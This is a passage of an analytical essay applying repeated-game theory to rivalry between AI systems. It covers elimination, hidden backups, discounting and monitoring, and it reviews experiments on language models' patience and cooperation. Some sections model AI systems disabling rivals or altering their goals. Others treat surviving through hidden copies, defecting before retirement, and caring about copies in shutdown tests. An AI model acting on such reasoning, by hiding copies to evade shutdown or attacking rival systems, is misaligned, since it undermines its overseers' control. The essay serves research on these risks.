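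We can learn little about patience from this experiment, because everyone knew when the game would end. Its main value is in showing that players may arm out of fear, a motive that the models of permanent advantage leave out. Strikes brought no loot, and perfectly rational players who cared only about money would never have struck or bought rockets. Of the students who bought rockets in the first version or the one with hidden arsenals, 82% gave protection as their reason. Fear of an attack may be enough to start a war even when no player would gain from winning it.

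### Elimination, damage and AI systems

Whether this applies to AI systems depends on what a defeated system would lose. A rival could gain a lasting advantage without deleting every copy of it, for example by seizing a data centre and using the hardware in the next fight.

McBride and Skaperdas (2005), in *Explaining Conflict in Low-Income Countries*, considered partial losses of this kind. In one version of their model, evenly matched sides must fight at least two battles before either is eliminated. The winner of the first battle has a 3/4 chance of winning the second, which would end the war. If it loses, the sides are equal again. They concluded that requiring more victories to eliminate a rival makes peace more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

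In the example with a prize of 1, this raises the δ at which equal players start a war from 0.83 to about 0.93. But once one side has won a battle, fighting on is better than settling if δ is about 0.87 or more. Players with a δ of 0.9 would therefore keep the peace while they were equal, but might finish a war that began by accident.

A partial victory can also be tempting, even if it never leads to elimination. Suppose a fight has a 10% chance of letting the winner seize so much hardware that both sides can halve their spending on arms afterwards. In the example, this is as tempting as a 5% chance of elimination, and fighting is worthwhile when δ is above 0.99. A victory that left both sides spending as much on arms as before would not be tempting unless the seized hardware made the winner more productive.

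Altering a system's goals may be closer to complete elimination. If a rival changed the goals of every copy, the hardware and most of the software would survive, but nothing would pursue the original goals. This could be worse for those goals than deletion, because the altered system might work for the rival. Backups protect against this only if an unaltered copy survives and can regain its influence.

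Backups that survive can remove the reason to fight. If a defeated system returns after a while from a hidden copy, as strong as before, the winner saves on arms only while its rival is away. In the example, fighting is worthwhile only if the average absence is longer than 5/e rounds, where e is the chance that victory drives the loser away. That threshold is 5 rounds if e is 100% and 500 if e is 1%. If the absence is shorter, no amount of patience makes fighting worthwhile.

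The winner must also know that it has won. It is difficult to prove that every copy of a model is gone, so an AI system might never be sure that it had eliminated a rival, and might keep up its defences in case the rival came back. Winning would then save it nothing, and in the example that saving was the only reason to fight. The permanent-victory assumption therefore seems to fit a rival that depends on a few large data centres better than one with many hidden backups.

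There is very little evidence for choosing between these assumptions. The experiments above all used people, mostly students playing for small sums, and none of the repeated-game tests of language models in earlier sections let one model eliminate another. There also seem to be no published estimates of how likely a fight between advanced AI systems is to cause permanent losses, or of how much such systems would spend on defense. A useful experiment would give models a small chance of eliminating a rival and vary that chance separately from the chance of another round, since in theory the effect of each depends on the other.

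## How patient the players are

A player who is certain to be around next year may still care very little about next year. The discount factor combines these two things, and it helps to separate them:

δ = s × e^(−rΔ)

Here s is the chance that the relationship survives to the next round, r is the player's yearly rate of time preference, and Δ is the time between rounds in years. If rivals are the only danger, invulnerability raises s to 1. It has no effect on r, so an AI system that no rival could delete might still prefer a small gain today to a large one next month.

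The time between rounds often matters more than the discount rate r or the chance that the relationship ends. The table gives the discount factor δ for a player with r = 0.05, who values next year's payoffs about 5% less than this year's. The last column adds a 50% chance each year that the relationship ends.

| Time between rounds | δ with no risk of ending | δ with a 50% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
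| 1 second | 0.999999998 | 0.99999998 |
| 1 day | 0.9999 | 0.998 |
| 1 month | 0.996 | 0.94 |
| 1 year | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 5 years | 0.78 | 0.02 |

Players who meet every day are patient enough to sustain every equilibrium of the running game discussed so far, even if the relationship has a 50% chance of ending within the year. For players who meet once a year, the same risk lowers δ from 0.95 to 0.48, just below the 0.5 that grim trigger requires. Invulnerability therefore matters most to players who meet rarely.

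Δ depends on how long a player can profit from a deviation before the other responds, so the fast computation of AI systems doesn't necessarily make it small. If a rival checks its logs once a month, a round lasts a month, however many decisions the two systems make in between. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of language models bargaining over supply contracts, similarly notes that the models exchange offers within seconds, while human review and approval set the pace of the business that depends on them. Responding faster also has a drawback when signals are noisy, since each round then contains less evidence.

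### What could shorten an AI system's horizon

A developer could retire a system that no rival can destroy. If nobody knows when this will happen, the risk lowers s. A date that both players know has a much larger effect, because backward reasoning then leaves mutual defection in every round as the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the running game. A published retirement date would therefore rule out feuds as well as cooperation. Two cooperating systems would each lose 2 per round, while two systems in the feud that averages −2.75 would each gain 3.75.

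If a system may be replaced by a newer model, its δ depends on how much it cares about its successor. Suppose there is a 1/3 chance of replacement each round, and time preference is negligible. A system that cares nothing for its successor has a δ of 2/3. If it gives the successor's payoffs half the weight of its own (and halves the weight again for each later successor), δ is 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83. If it treats successors as itself, δ is 1. All three values are high enough for cooperation under grim trigger, and cooperation is more secure at the higher values. Only the last is high enough for the worst feud, with three rounds of Harm in every four, which needs a δ of about 0.87.

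The shutdown tests described in *How to Count AIs* suggest that some models care about their copies, but a model could reasonably care about its copies and not about a successor with different training. If the rival forgives all past defections whenever a new model takes over, a system that expects to be replaced next week can defect without harming its successor, however much it cares about that successor.

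Retraining can change a system's goals while leaving it running. The effect on its horizon depends on its current goals. A system that wants to win as many contracts as possible while it has its present goals may not value the contracts it wins after retraining. A system that wants to protect a forest would still regard the forest's later destruction as a loss, even if it will no longer care about the forest by then. The threat of a later punishment can therefore deter it even if it expects to be retrained first.

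Instructions can also limit a system to one task. An agent whose only goal is to finish a job by Friday has no reason to worry about retaliation on Saturday. The company that runs it may well start another agent on Monday, in which case the company is the player with the long horizon. The company can maintain peace only if it gives its agents a reason to care about what happens after they finish.

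### How patience cuts both ways

The next table converts the thresholds from earlier sections into time, again for a player with r = 0.05 and no risk that the relationship ends.

| Outcome in the running game | Lowest δ | Longest time between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | any | no limit |
| Feud, one round of Harm for each Defect | 0.25 | 28 years |
| Cooperation backed by a round of mutual Harm | 0.29 | 25 years |
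| Cooperation under grim trigger | 0.50 | 14 years |
| Feud, two rounds of Harm for each Defect | 0.64 | 9 years |
| Feud, three rounds of Harm for each Defect | 0.87 | 2.8 years |

Cooperation under grim trigger is sustainable with rounds up to about five times as long as the deepest feud allows. Players with a δ between 0.5 and 0.87 can cooperate but can't sustain that feud, so moderate patience has an advantage. Greater patience makes cooperation less risky but also allows worse feuds.

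Mutual defection is an equilibrium at every level of patience, so evidence that two AI systems are very patient would show only that they could cooperate.

### When one player is more patient

Two AI systems with different developers may well differ in patience, which lets them trade payoffs over time in a way that equally patient players cannot. Lehrer and Pauzner (1999) proved a folk theorem for two such players in *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences*. The impatient player takes its gains early and the patient one later, so each gives up payoffs that matter less to it.

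Suppose player A has a δ of 0.6 and player B a δ of 0.9. In the first round of the running game, A defects while B cooperates. After that they alternate between a round in which both cooperate and a round in which only B defects.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Discounted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3.13 |
| Player B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.55 |

Both do better than the 3 they would get by always cooperating. No constant division can match this, because if A averaged 3.13 in every round, B could get at most 2.81. The arrangement is subgame-perfect if the players answer any deviation with one round of mutual Harm, repeat that round if either doesn't play Harm, and then continue from round 2.

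The danger in such a trade is that the impatient player takes its gains and then stops cooperating. Without Harm, each player's minmax payoff is 1. Suppose A defects on B in the first round and B defects on A in every later round. The plan is worth 2 to A at the start, but from the second round on, A gets 0 in every round when it could get at least 1 by defecting. Lehrer and Pauzner found that many plans fail this way no matter how patient the players are.

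The plans that survive must be *sequentially individually rational*, meaning that after every round, the rest of the plan is still worth at least the minmax payoff to each player. Harm makes this condition easier to meet, because with a minmax payoff of −3, A can no longer escape the plan above by defecting. *Characterizing the limit set of perfect and public equilibrium payoffs* (Sugaya, 2015) extended the folk theorem for such plans to players who see only a noisy public signal.

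*A folk theorem for repeated games with unequal discounting* (Chen and Takahashi, 2012) covers any number of players, under two conditions. The rest of the plan must always be worth strictly more to each player than their minmax payoff, and no two players may have equivalent payoffs over the whole repeated game. A difference in patience can help meet the second condition. Copies of one AI system that want the same thing would normally fail it, but if one copy expects to retire sooner, the group can favour it by taking their shared gains earlier. Sugaya left open whether this also works when monitoring is imperfect.

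These differences remain when players interact more often. In the theorems, both discount factors approach 1 while the players' relative patience stays fixed, which is roughly what happens when rounds get shorter and each player's r stays the same. Invulnerability can magnify the difference. Suppose A's rate of time preference is 20% a year and B's is 2%. A then discounts the future ten times as fast as B if there is no risk of the relationship ending, but only about 1.25 times as fast if it has a 50% chance of ending each year.

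Unequal patience may also help players choose an equilibrium. *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* reports an experiment on repeated coordination games in which even small differences in players' discount factors significantly reduced coordination failures. The less patient players got the higher payoffs first. This gives players a convention for taking turns, which they would lack if they were identical.

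A convention of this kind works only if the players know which of them is less patient. Players who know only that both are very patient have fewer options, but Cavounidis and colleagues proved that a version of the folk theorem still holds in that case under perfect monitoring.

### Do language models discount the future?

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether language models are more or less patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) used sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and found that every model tested discounted the future more steeply than humans do. Later studies mostly find the opposite. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries and placed the models towards the patient end. But the answers from four of the models implied a δ above 1, which would mean that money becomes more valuable the longer one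 waits for it. A player with such a δ has no discounted average payoff in an infinite game.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave language models a standard questionnaire with choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. They estimated a discount rate k, where a reward x after a delay of d days is worth x/(1 + kd) today. The human benchmark was about 0.013, and the models' rates were three to eight times lower. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 today to a person and $89 to $95 to a model.

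The same researchers found that this patience was unstable. They asked 30 models to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, and sometimes set a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model the study focused on, still chose the larger sum in about half of the cases with a deadline, depending on the order of the options. Only frontier models such as Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose sensibly at least 95% of the time. Reasoning step by step made Qwen3-4B less patient but made an 8-billion-parameter version of the model more patient.

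*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) casts further doubt on whether these models have a fixed rate of time preference. A player with any consistent preference should be more willing to wait when the delay is shorter or the reward for waiting is larger. Most of the models tested, including several reasoning models, did not show this pattern.

Larger models may discount the future more regularly, but not with the constant δ that repeated-game theory assumes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and various sums later. Its choices fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, rather than the exponential curve that a constant δ would produce. The hyperbolic fit improved as models got larger, although the study left out models whose answers were too inconsistent.

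A hyperbolic discounter gives extra weight to the present. *Repeated games with present-biased preferences* (Chade, Prokopovych and Smith, 2008) studies players who multiply the value of every later round by an additional factor β. In the running game, this raises grim trigger's threshold for δ from 0.5 to 1/(1 + β), or about 0.59 when β = 0.7. This modest increase would hardly matter for two systems that interact daily.

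A model's apparent patience is also fairly easy to change. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt emphasised the future. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a pattern to Qwen3-4B's internal activity that raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. All of these studies used hypothetical money, which a language model cannot spend, so they are weak evidence about how an AI agent would weigh the later rounds of a real conflict.

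### What happens when the horizon changes

Another approach is to vary the future that models face in a repeated game and see whether they cooperate more. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* with groups of nine language-model agents. In each round, one agent could give up 1 point so that another gained 5. The agents then switched roles and partners, so nobody could repay a favour directly, but recipients could post public messages about how their partners had behaved.

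An agent that refuses to give saves 1 point now and risks losing 5 in the next round, so cooperation can be an equilibrium if the discount factor δ is at least 1/5. The table shows how often the agents cooperated when the prompt stated a δ of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.99.

| Model | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen3-235B | 4% | 36% | 69% |
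| Kimi-K2 | 52% | 65% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 27% | 90% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 1% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 62% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 99% |

DeepSeek's reasoning mode and o4-mini behaved much as the theory predicts. DeepSeek's written reasoning compared the point saved with the likely damage to its reputation, and reached different conclusions at 0.1 and 0.5. GPT-4o mini cooperated almost every time, even when cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

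In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, using the running game's payoffs but without Harm. They varied the probability that a match ended after each round, setting it at 10%, 25% or 75% (a δ of 0.9, 0.75 or 0.25). Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 85%, 77% and 2% of the time, respectively. GPT-4o mini cooperated 88%, 87% and 96% of the time, so it cooperated most at a δ of 0.25, where cooperation could not be an equilibrium.

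Strategies that scored well gained copies between the five phases of each tournament. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, GPT-4o mini died out by the third phase, and Gemini made up 16 of the 24 players at the end. Payne and Alloui-Cros had other models classify a sample of the players' explanations. In that tournament, 146 of 148 explanations from Gemini mentioned how long the match might last, compared with 3 of 10 from GPT-4o mini. They ran each tournament only once, so the exact shares mean little, but a fall in cooperation from 77% to 2% is unlikely to be due to chance.

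Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) got a different result in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*. They gave six models the prisoner's dilemma that people had played in Dal Bó's earlier experiment. In that game, grim trigger needs a δ of at least 0.54.

| Chance of continuing | People | Average of six models | Claude 3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 100% | 2% |
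| 0.75 | 38% | 38% | 99% | 1% |

People cooperated more when the game was expected to last longer, while the models' average cooperation rate barely changed. That average hides opposite habits, since Claude 3.5 almost always cooperated and DeepSeek-R1 almost never did, regardless of the game's expected length.

The wording of the game affected cooperation more than the probability of another round did. The models cooperated 33% of the time when the game was described as having no chance of continuing and 16% when it was described as lasting exactly one round, although the two games are the same. Claude 3.5 cooperated 100% of the time with the first description and 37.5% with the second. Mentioning the chance of another round, even when it was 0, seems to have encouraged some models to cooperate.

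### Why the results conflict

The results differ partly because the experiments used different models and tested different ranges of horizons. GPT-4o mini behaved consistently, cooperating regardless of the horizon in both experiments that included it. Zhu and colleagues and Payne and Alloui-Cros each included a horizon far below the threshold for cooperation, where a model that understands the game should change its behaviour. *CoopEval*, which found little response to the horizon in its prisoner's dilemma, tested only values above the threshold.

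Neither explanation fully accounts for DeepSeek-R1. At a continuation probability of 0.75 in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, grim trigger is better than always defecting if the other player has more than a 31% chance of using it, but DeepSeek-R1 cooperated only 1% of the time. It may have predicted that its opponents would defect, or analysed the game as if it had only one round. A newer DeepSeek model cooperated in every round in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues at a δ of 0.99, but their prompts also explained how to check for a profitable deviation and provided a public record of behaviour. The model still cooperated every time without the explanation, so that was probably not essential, but the public record was essential because the model never cooperated without it.

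A stated discount factor is a rule for calculating the score, so following it shows that a model can apply the rule and pursue the goal it was given, not that the model is patient. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the games described as infinite stopped after 36 rounds, whatever the discount factor. When the prompt instead announced exactly 36 rounds, DeepSeek's reasoning mode went from always cooperating to never cooperating. The number of rounds played was the same, so the agents were responding to the description of the future.

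A continuation probability is somewhat more realistic, because it determines how long the match lasts. But it affects only s, and a model that responds to it correctly could have any rate of time preference. In a match that takes a few minutes, r has almost no effect.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* distinguishes the patience that a prompt assigns to an agent from the real cost of delay to the firm it represents, and treats the first as something the firm can choose. A firm that loses money every day could still tell its agent to bargain as if delay cost nothing. If AI developers do the same, a system's patience will be partly a design decision, and a rival that knows which model it faces may still not know how patient that model has been told to be.

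## How well the players can observe each other

In all the calculations for the running game, each player sees exactly what the other did. Two AI systems would more likely have to infer each other's actions from logs, outages and other indirect evidence. When that evidence can be misleading, players sometimes punish an opponent who did nothing wrong, and patience alone no longer guarantees cooperation.

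### An alarm that is sometimes wrong

Suppose the players in the running game can't see each other's actions. They share a public alarm, which sounds in 5% of rounds when both cooperate and in 95% of rounds when either one defects or uses Harm. (The payoffs are now averages of variable results, so a player cannot work out the other's action from what it earned.)

Under grim trigger, the first alarm ends cooperation for good. Since each round of cooperation has a 5% chance of being the last, cooperation lasts 20 rounds on average. Its value V satisfies

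V = (1 − δ) × 3 + δ(0.95V + 0.05 × 1)

which gives V = (3 − 2.95δ)/(1 − 0.95δ). At δ = 0.99 this is only about 1.34, and it falls to 1 as δ approaches 1. Greater patience makes grim trigger worse, because a patient player gives little weight to 20 good rounds followed by an endless run of bad ones.

Shorter punishments avoid this. Suppose that after an alarm both players defect for T rounds, ignore any alarms in the meantime, and then cooperate again. At the start of a punishment the future is worth P = (1 − δᵀ) × 1 + δᵀV. Replacing the final 1 in the equation above with P and solving for V gives

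V = 1 + 2/(1 + 0.05(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ))

Defecting earns an extra 2 now and raises the chance of punishment by 90 percentage points. It doesn't pay if

0.9(δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)(V − 1) ≥ 2

The table evaluates both formulas at δ = 0.99.

| Rounds of punishment | Value of cooperating | Expected loss from defecting | Does it deter a gain of 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.91 | 1.7 | no |
| 2 | 2.82 | 3.2 | yes |
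| 10 | 2.36 | 11.6 | yes |
| Forever | 1.34 | 30 | yes |

One round of punishment is too short to deter defection at any discount factor, but two rounds are enough whenever δ is above about 0.69. The players can still deter defection if they toss a public coin that adds the second round only 19% of the time, and this raises the value to 2.89.

No scheme that punishes both players together can improve on 2.89, at least if nobody randomises while cooperating. The limit comes from a formula in Fudenberg and Levine (2005), in *Continuous Time Limits of Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*. If u is the payoff from cooperating, g the gain from defecting, p the chance of a false alarm and q the chance of an alarm after a defection, the best value is

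u − pg/(q − p)

In this example, that is 3 − 0.05 × 2/0.9, or about 2.89. The formula does not include the discount factor, so once the players are patient enough to deter defection, more patience brings no further gain.

Harsher punishments don't help either. Under perfect monitoring, a threat of Harm didn't lower the players' payoffs because nobody had to carry it out. With this alarm, the players would have to carry it out after about one cooperative round in 20. Replacing the two rounds of defection with one round of mutual Harm would lower the value from 2.82 to 2.67, even if each player could confirm that the other had taken part.

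Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, used the same logic to explain price wars. In their model, the firms in a cartel restrict output but can monitor each other only through the market price. If the price falls below a trigger level, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time. In equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows this, so they all know that the low price came from weak demand. They go through with the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices, cheating would become profitable. Two AI systems might likewise break off cooperation from time to time although neither had broken an agreement, and an outsider could easily mistake this for bad faith.

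### Noise also weakens feuds

Feuds depend on monitoring too, since the players must notice when somebody stops using Harm. Suppose an alarm sounds in 5% of rounds when both use Harm as expected, and more often when one of them doesn't. A player who defects instead gains 1. To prevent this, the players must reward a quiet round with some relief later. The same algebra gives the lowest value they can sustain while treating both alike:

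−4 + (1 − p)/(q − p)

The next table compares this with the best cooperation, again with a 5% rate of false alarms and very patient players.

| Chance that the alarm catches a deviation | Best joint cooperation | Worst joint feud |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.89 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 2.78 | −1.89 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 10% | none | none |
| 6% | none | none |

"None" means that the players can do no better, or no worse, than mutual defection. A poor alarm damages feuds more than it damages cooperation. Incentives reduce cooperating players' payoffs only after a false alarm, which is rare. Feuding players must grant relief after almost every round, because the alarm rarely sounds when both comply.

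This comparison assumes that both kinds of deviation are equally easy to detect. A cyberattack may be easier to notice than a quiet breach of an agreement. If so, the players would detect a missing attack more reliably than a hidden defection. The feud that averages −2.75 needs an alarm that catches at least 81% of deviations.

### When the evidence identifies the culprit

A further weakness of the shared alarm is that it sounds equally often whether A or B has defected, so the players can respond only by hurting both. In *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin (1994) showed that when signals help identify who defected, players can instead transfer payoffs from the suspect to the other player. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as any deviation by the other.

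Suppose each player in the running game has its own public alarm, which sounds in 5% of rounds when that player cooperates and in 95% when it defects. The players could follow these rules:

1. Both cooperate until exactly one alarm sounds.
2. If it is A's alarm, A cooperates in the next round while B defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. The roles are reversed if it is B's.
3. If the paying player's alarm sounds again during this round, it pays for another round. Otherwise both return to cooperating.

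A player who defects gains 2 but loses about 2.8 in later rounds, so defecting leaves that player worse off. Patient players average about 2.95 each, compared with at most 2.89 with a shared alarm. The average stays below 3 because a round of repayment gives the pair 5 in total instead of 6.

Players can reduce this loss further by letting false alarms cancel out. Over a long period, A's and B's alarms will sound about equally often, so the players can keep a running account and make repayments only when one of them is far behind. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin proved that sufficiently patient players can get as close to full cooperation as they like. Their theorem also covers bad outcomes, so better evidence about who did what is not enough to ensure a good equilibrium.

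Knowing who defected matters most when the evidence is weak. If a shared alarm sounds in 5% of rounds when both players cooperate and 6% when one defects, the formula for the best joint value gives 3 − 0.05 × 2/0.01 = −7, so cooperation is not worthwhile however patient the players are. If a separate alarm of the same quality monitors each player, they can cooperate, but only if they are extremely patient.

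### How much information is enough

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, worked out how patience and the quality of evidence trade off. They proved that every Nash equilibrium must satisfy

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance]

All the quantities except δ are averages over the whole game, with later rounds discounted.

- The *deviation gain* is what a player would gain per round by following some rule for disobeying, such as defecting whenever it should cooperate.
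- *Detectability* measures how far this deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. For each signal, take the change in its probability, square it and divide by its original probability. The sum over all signals is the *χ²-divergence*.
- *Payoff variance* is how much the player's payoff varies from round to round when everyone follows the equilibrium. Players who always got exactly the same payoff could not be rewarding or punishing anybody.
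- The factor δ/(1 − δ) measures how much the future matters. It is 99 when δ is 0.99.

For an alarm that sounds 5% of the time under cooperation and 6% after a defection, detectability is

(0.05 − 0.06)²/0.05 + (0.95 − 0.94)²/0.95 ≈ 0.0021

For the alarm that sounds 95% of the time after a defection, it is about 17, which is roughly 8,000 times higher.

Suppose each player has its own 5%-or-6% alarm, and they want to cooperate in 90% of rounds, with A exploiting B in 5% and B exploiting A in the other 5%. Each would average 2.95 per round, with a variance of about 0.65. A player who always defected would gain 1.85 per round on average, and the average detectability of this deviation is 0.002. At δ = 0.99, the right-hand side of the bound is √(99 × 0.002 × 0.65), or about 0.36, which is far below 1.85, so no equilibrium produces this pattern. The pattern satisfies the bound only if δ is at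 least about 0.9996.

The proof has three steps:

1. A deviation changes the probabilities of the signals. It can cost the player future payoffs only if those payoffs depend on the signals. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the expected loss to the square root of detectability times the variance of the future payoffs. If deviating is unprofitable, this variance must therefore be large enough.
2. Each round needs its own share of this variance, and the shares add up. All of it has to come from differences in what the player actually earns from round to round, and those are limited.
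3. Sugaya and Wolitzky then average over all rounds. A player might have a very strong incentive in one particular round if the whole future depended on it, but this would leave weaker incentives for the other rounds.

Because of the square root, the future must carry four times as much weight to deter a temptation twice as large. When players review their conduct over a longer period, the number of alarms varies more by chance, so any one alarm is less likely to decide the outcome. Opinion polls improve slowly with sample size for a similar reason.

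The bound also applies when signals are private. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for a hypothetical version of the game in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately tells each player what to do. If the players can't sustain cooperation with this mediator's help, they can't sustain it under any other way of distributing the same information among them.

They also proved a partial converse. If signals are public, each player's signal depends only on that player's action, and no signal is too rare, then cooperation is possible when detectability is much larger than 1 − δ. The gap between the two results is wide, so the bound is more useful for ruling out cooperation than for showing that it is possible. In one version of their prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 1, an average payoff of 0.9 requires detectability to be at least twice 1 − δ, but the proof guarantees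 that payoff only when detectability is at least about 340 times 1 − δ.

### Larger groups

Monitoring becomes harder when more than two AI systems interact. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study groups in which chance affects each member's results independently. They measure information by *channel capacity*, the most that a round's signals can reduce uncertainty about everyone's results. Cooperation fails if channel capacity per player is much smaller than 1 − δ. To cooperate, a group of 1,000 therefore needs about ten times as much information as a group of 100, or a future about ten times as long.

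A single statistic, such as a market price, carries roughly the same amount of information however many players there are. Separate records for each member, such as eBay ratings, provide more information as the group grows. Random audits of individual members come close to the best possible use of a limited amount of information, so the group doesn't have to watch everyone all the time.

Punishing the whole group works much worse. If each of 100 members has a 5% chance of a bad result by accident, at least one bad result occurs in over 99% of rounds, so the group must tolerate several before punishing. But then a single defection rarely changes whether the group is punished. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that collective punishment can work only if the players' horizon grows almost exponentially with group size.

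Quebec's maple syrup cartel has more than 7,000 producers and accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales and punishes violators individually instead of starting a price war. It can impound a violator's syrup, impose fines and eventually seize the farm. A large group of AI systems would probably also need penalties aimed at individuals, so it would be important to know which system was responsible for a violation.

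### Finding the culprit among shared advisers

Attribution is harder when AI systems act through people. *Who Is Really Playing* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies several language models that each advise a large population of clients, who meet at random to play a game. Each model has the goal of helping its own clients do well and has information on the share of clients that every model advises. After each round, the models can see how often clients chose each action, but not which model advised them.

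In one of their examples, criminals in three roles (planners, burglars and drivers) each name an accomplice to the police. Under the agreed arrangement every burglar names the driver, but 1% too many burglars name the planner. Somebody has clearly deviated, yet all three models advise some burglars. The models solve this problem by investigating one model at a time:

1. The model under investigation occasionally makes a test move, telling all its clients in a role to take the same action. It chooses the times at random and keeps them secret.
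2. If another model is cheating often, one of its deviations will sooner or later coincide with a test. The combined change is then larger than the model under investigation could have caused alone, which clears it, and the investigation moves on to the next model.
3. If the model under investigation is itself the cheat, unexplained changes appear too often and nothing clears it. The others then hold it to its minmax payoff for a while.

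Shaki and colleagues use this method to prove a folk theorem for the models. Sufficiently patient models can approximate any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax payoff. The equilibrium is also approximate, so a model may gain by deviating, but no more than a small amount fixed in advance. The proof assumes that clients always follow the advice and are numerous enough that the observed frequencies contain almost no sampling error.

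Shared advice can produce cooperation even in a single round, without any monitoring. Suppose 90% of the players in a prisoner's dilemma take advice from one model and 10% from another. The large model's clients mostly meet each other, so with suitable payoffs it advises them to cooperate. The small model advises its clients to defect. In an example where each player loses 2 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect, and a lone cooperator loses 5, the large model's clients lose 2.3 on average. The small model's clients lose only 0.4, because most of their opponents cooperate.

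### Why acting faster can destroy cooperation

Under perfect monitoring, shorter rounds are an advantage, as in the earlier calculations of patience, because they bring δ closer to 1. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) separates three changes that are equivalent in that case: a lower interest rate, a shorter period during which actions stay fixed, and a shorter delay before information arrives. With imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate always makes cooperation easier, but the other two changes make it harder if the interest rate is already low.

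Suppose the evidence of cooperation in the running game is a public sign that appears at random moments, on average three times a day while both players cooperate and once every 20 days while either defects. If rounds last a day, no sign appears in about 5% of rounds when both cooperate and 95% when either defects, much like the original alarm. The table shows what happens if the players change their actions and respond to the evidence more than once a day, punishing both players only when a round passes without a sign.

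| Length of a round | No sign, both cooperate | No sign, one defects | Best joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 95% | 2.89 |
| 12 hours | 22% | 98% | 2.41 |
| 6 hours | 47% | 99% | 1.17 |
| 3 hours | 69% | 99% | below 1 |
| 1 hour | 88% | 99.8% | below 1 |

With rounds of three hours or less, the players do better by defecting, however patient they are. An hour without a sign is almost no evidence that anyone cheated, but the players would have to punish it to deter cheating. They also can't wait and judge the whole day, because once a sign had appeared in the morning, both would know that they had passed the day's test and could defect until midnight.

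Delaying the evidence restores some of the lost cooperation. If the players still moved every hour but saw the day's signs only at midnight, nobody would know during the day whether it was safe to defect. The best joint value would then be about 2.36.

Shorter rounds do less harm when the evidence of defection is rare bad news. Suppose an alarm sounds about once every 20 days under cooperation and three times a day during a defection. As rounds become very short, the best joint value approaches about 2.97. Daily rounds are still slightly better, because the players could require two alarms before punishing anyone and get 2.997.

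Fudenberg and Levine extended this comparison to evidence that fluctuates continuously, such as a measure of network traffic. In their model, one patient player faces a series of short-lived opponents. Cooperation disappears as rounds become very short if cheating changes only the average reading, but nearly full cooperation is possible if cheating also makes the readings more erratic. In *The Role of Information in Repeated Games with Frequent Actions*, Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2010) found a similar division for two long-lived players who move very often. The players can respond to sudden events with punishments that hurt them both, but they can use continuously fluctuating evidence only to transfer payoffs from one player to the other.

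The bound on deviation gains helps to explain why playing faster isn't the same as being more patient. When rounds become ten times shorter, 1 − δ and the amount of evidence in each round both fall to about a tenth, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Players who move every second can have a δ very close to 1, but this means little if they learn almost nothing about each other in a second.

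AI systems that act within milliseconds could therefore find cooperation harder than slower ones, if evidence of cheating builds up over days. They could respond by committing to fixed behavior for a day at a time, or by having a third party collect the evidence and release it in batches. With either approach, though, a real attack would go unanswered until the period ended. Systems that can inspect each other's code may be able to avoid this delay by making the evidence more informative.

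### When each player has its own evidence

Private evidence creates a different problem. Suppose each player has an alarm that only it can hear, which sounds in 5% of the rounds in which the other player cooperates and 95% of those in which the other defects. The alarms are *conditionally independent*, meaning that, given both players' actions, whether one alarm sounds doesn't change the probability that the other does.

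Two players might each plan to cooperate until their own alarm sounds, and then defect. If both cooperate in the first round and A's alarm sounds, A knows the alarm is false, because B's plan was to cooperate. A also learns nothing about whether B's alarm sounded. A's best move is therefore the same as if its own alarm had stayed silent. If A strictly prefers to cooperate after silence, it won't punish after an alarm, and if neither player punishes after an alarm, nothing deters defection.

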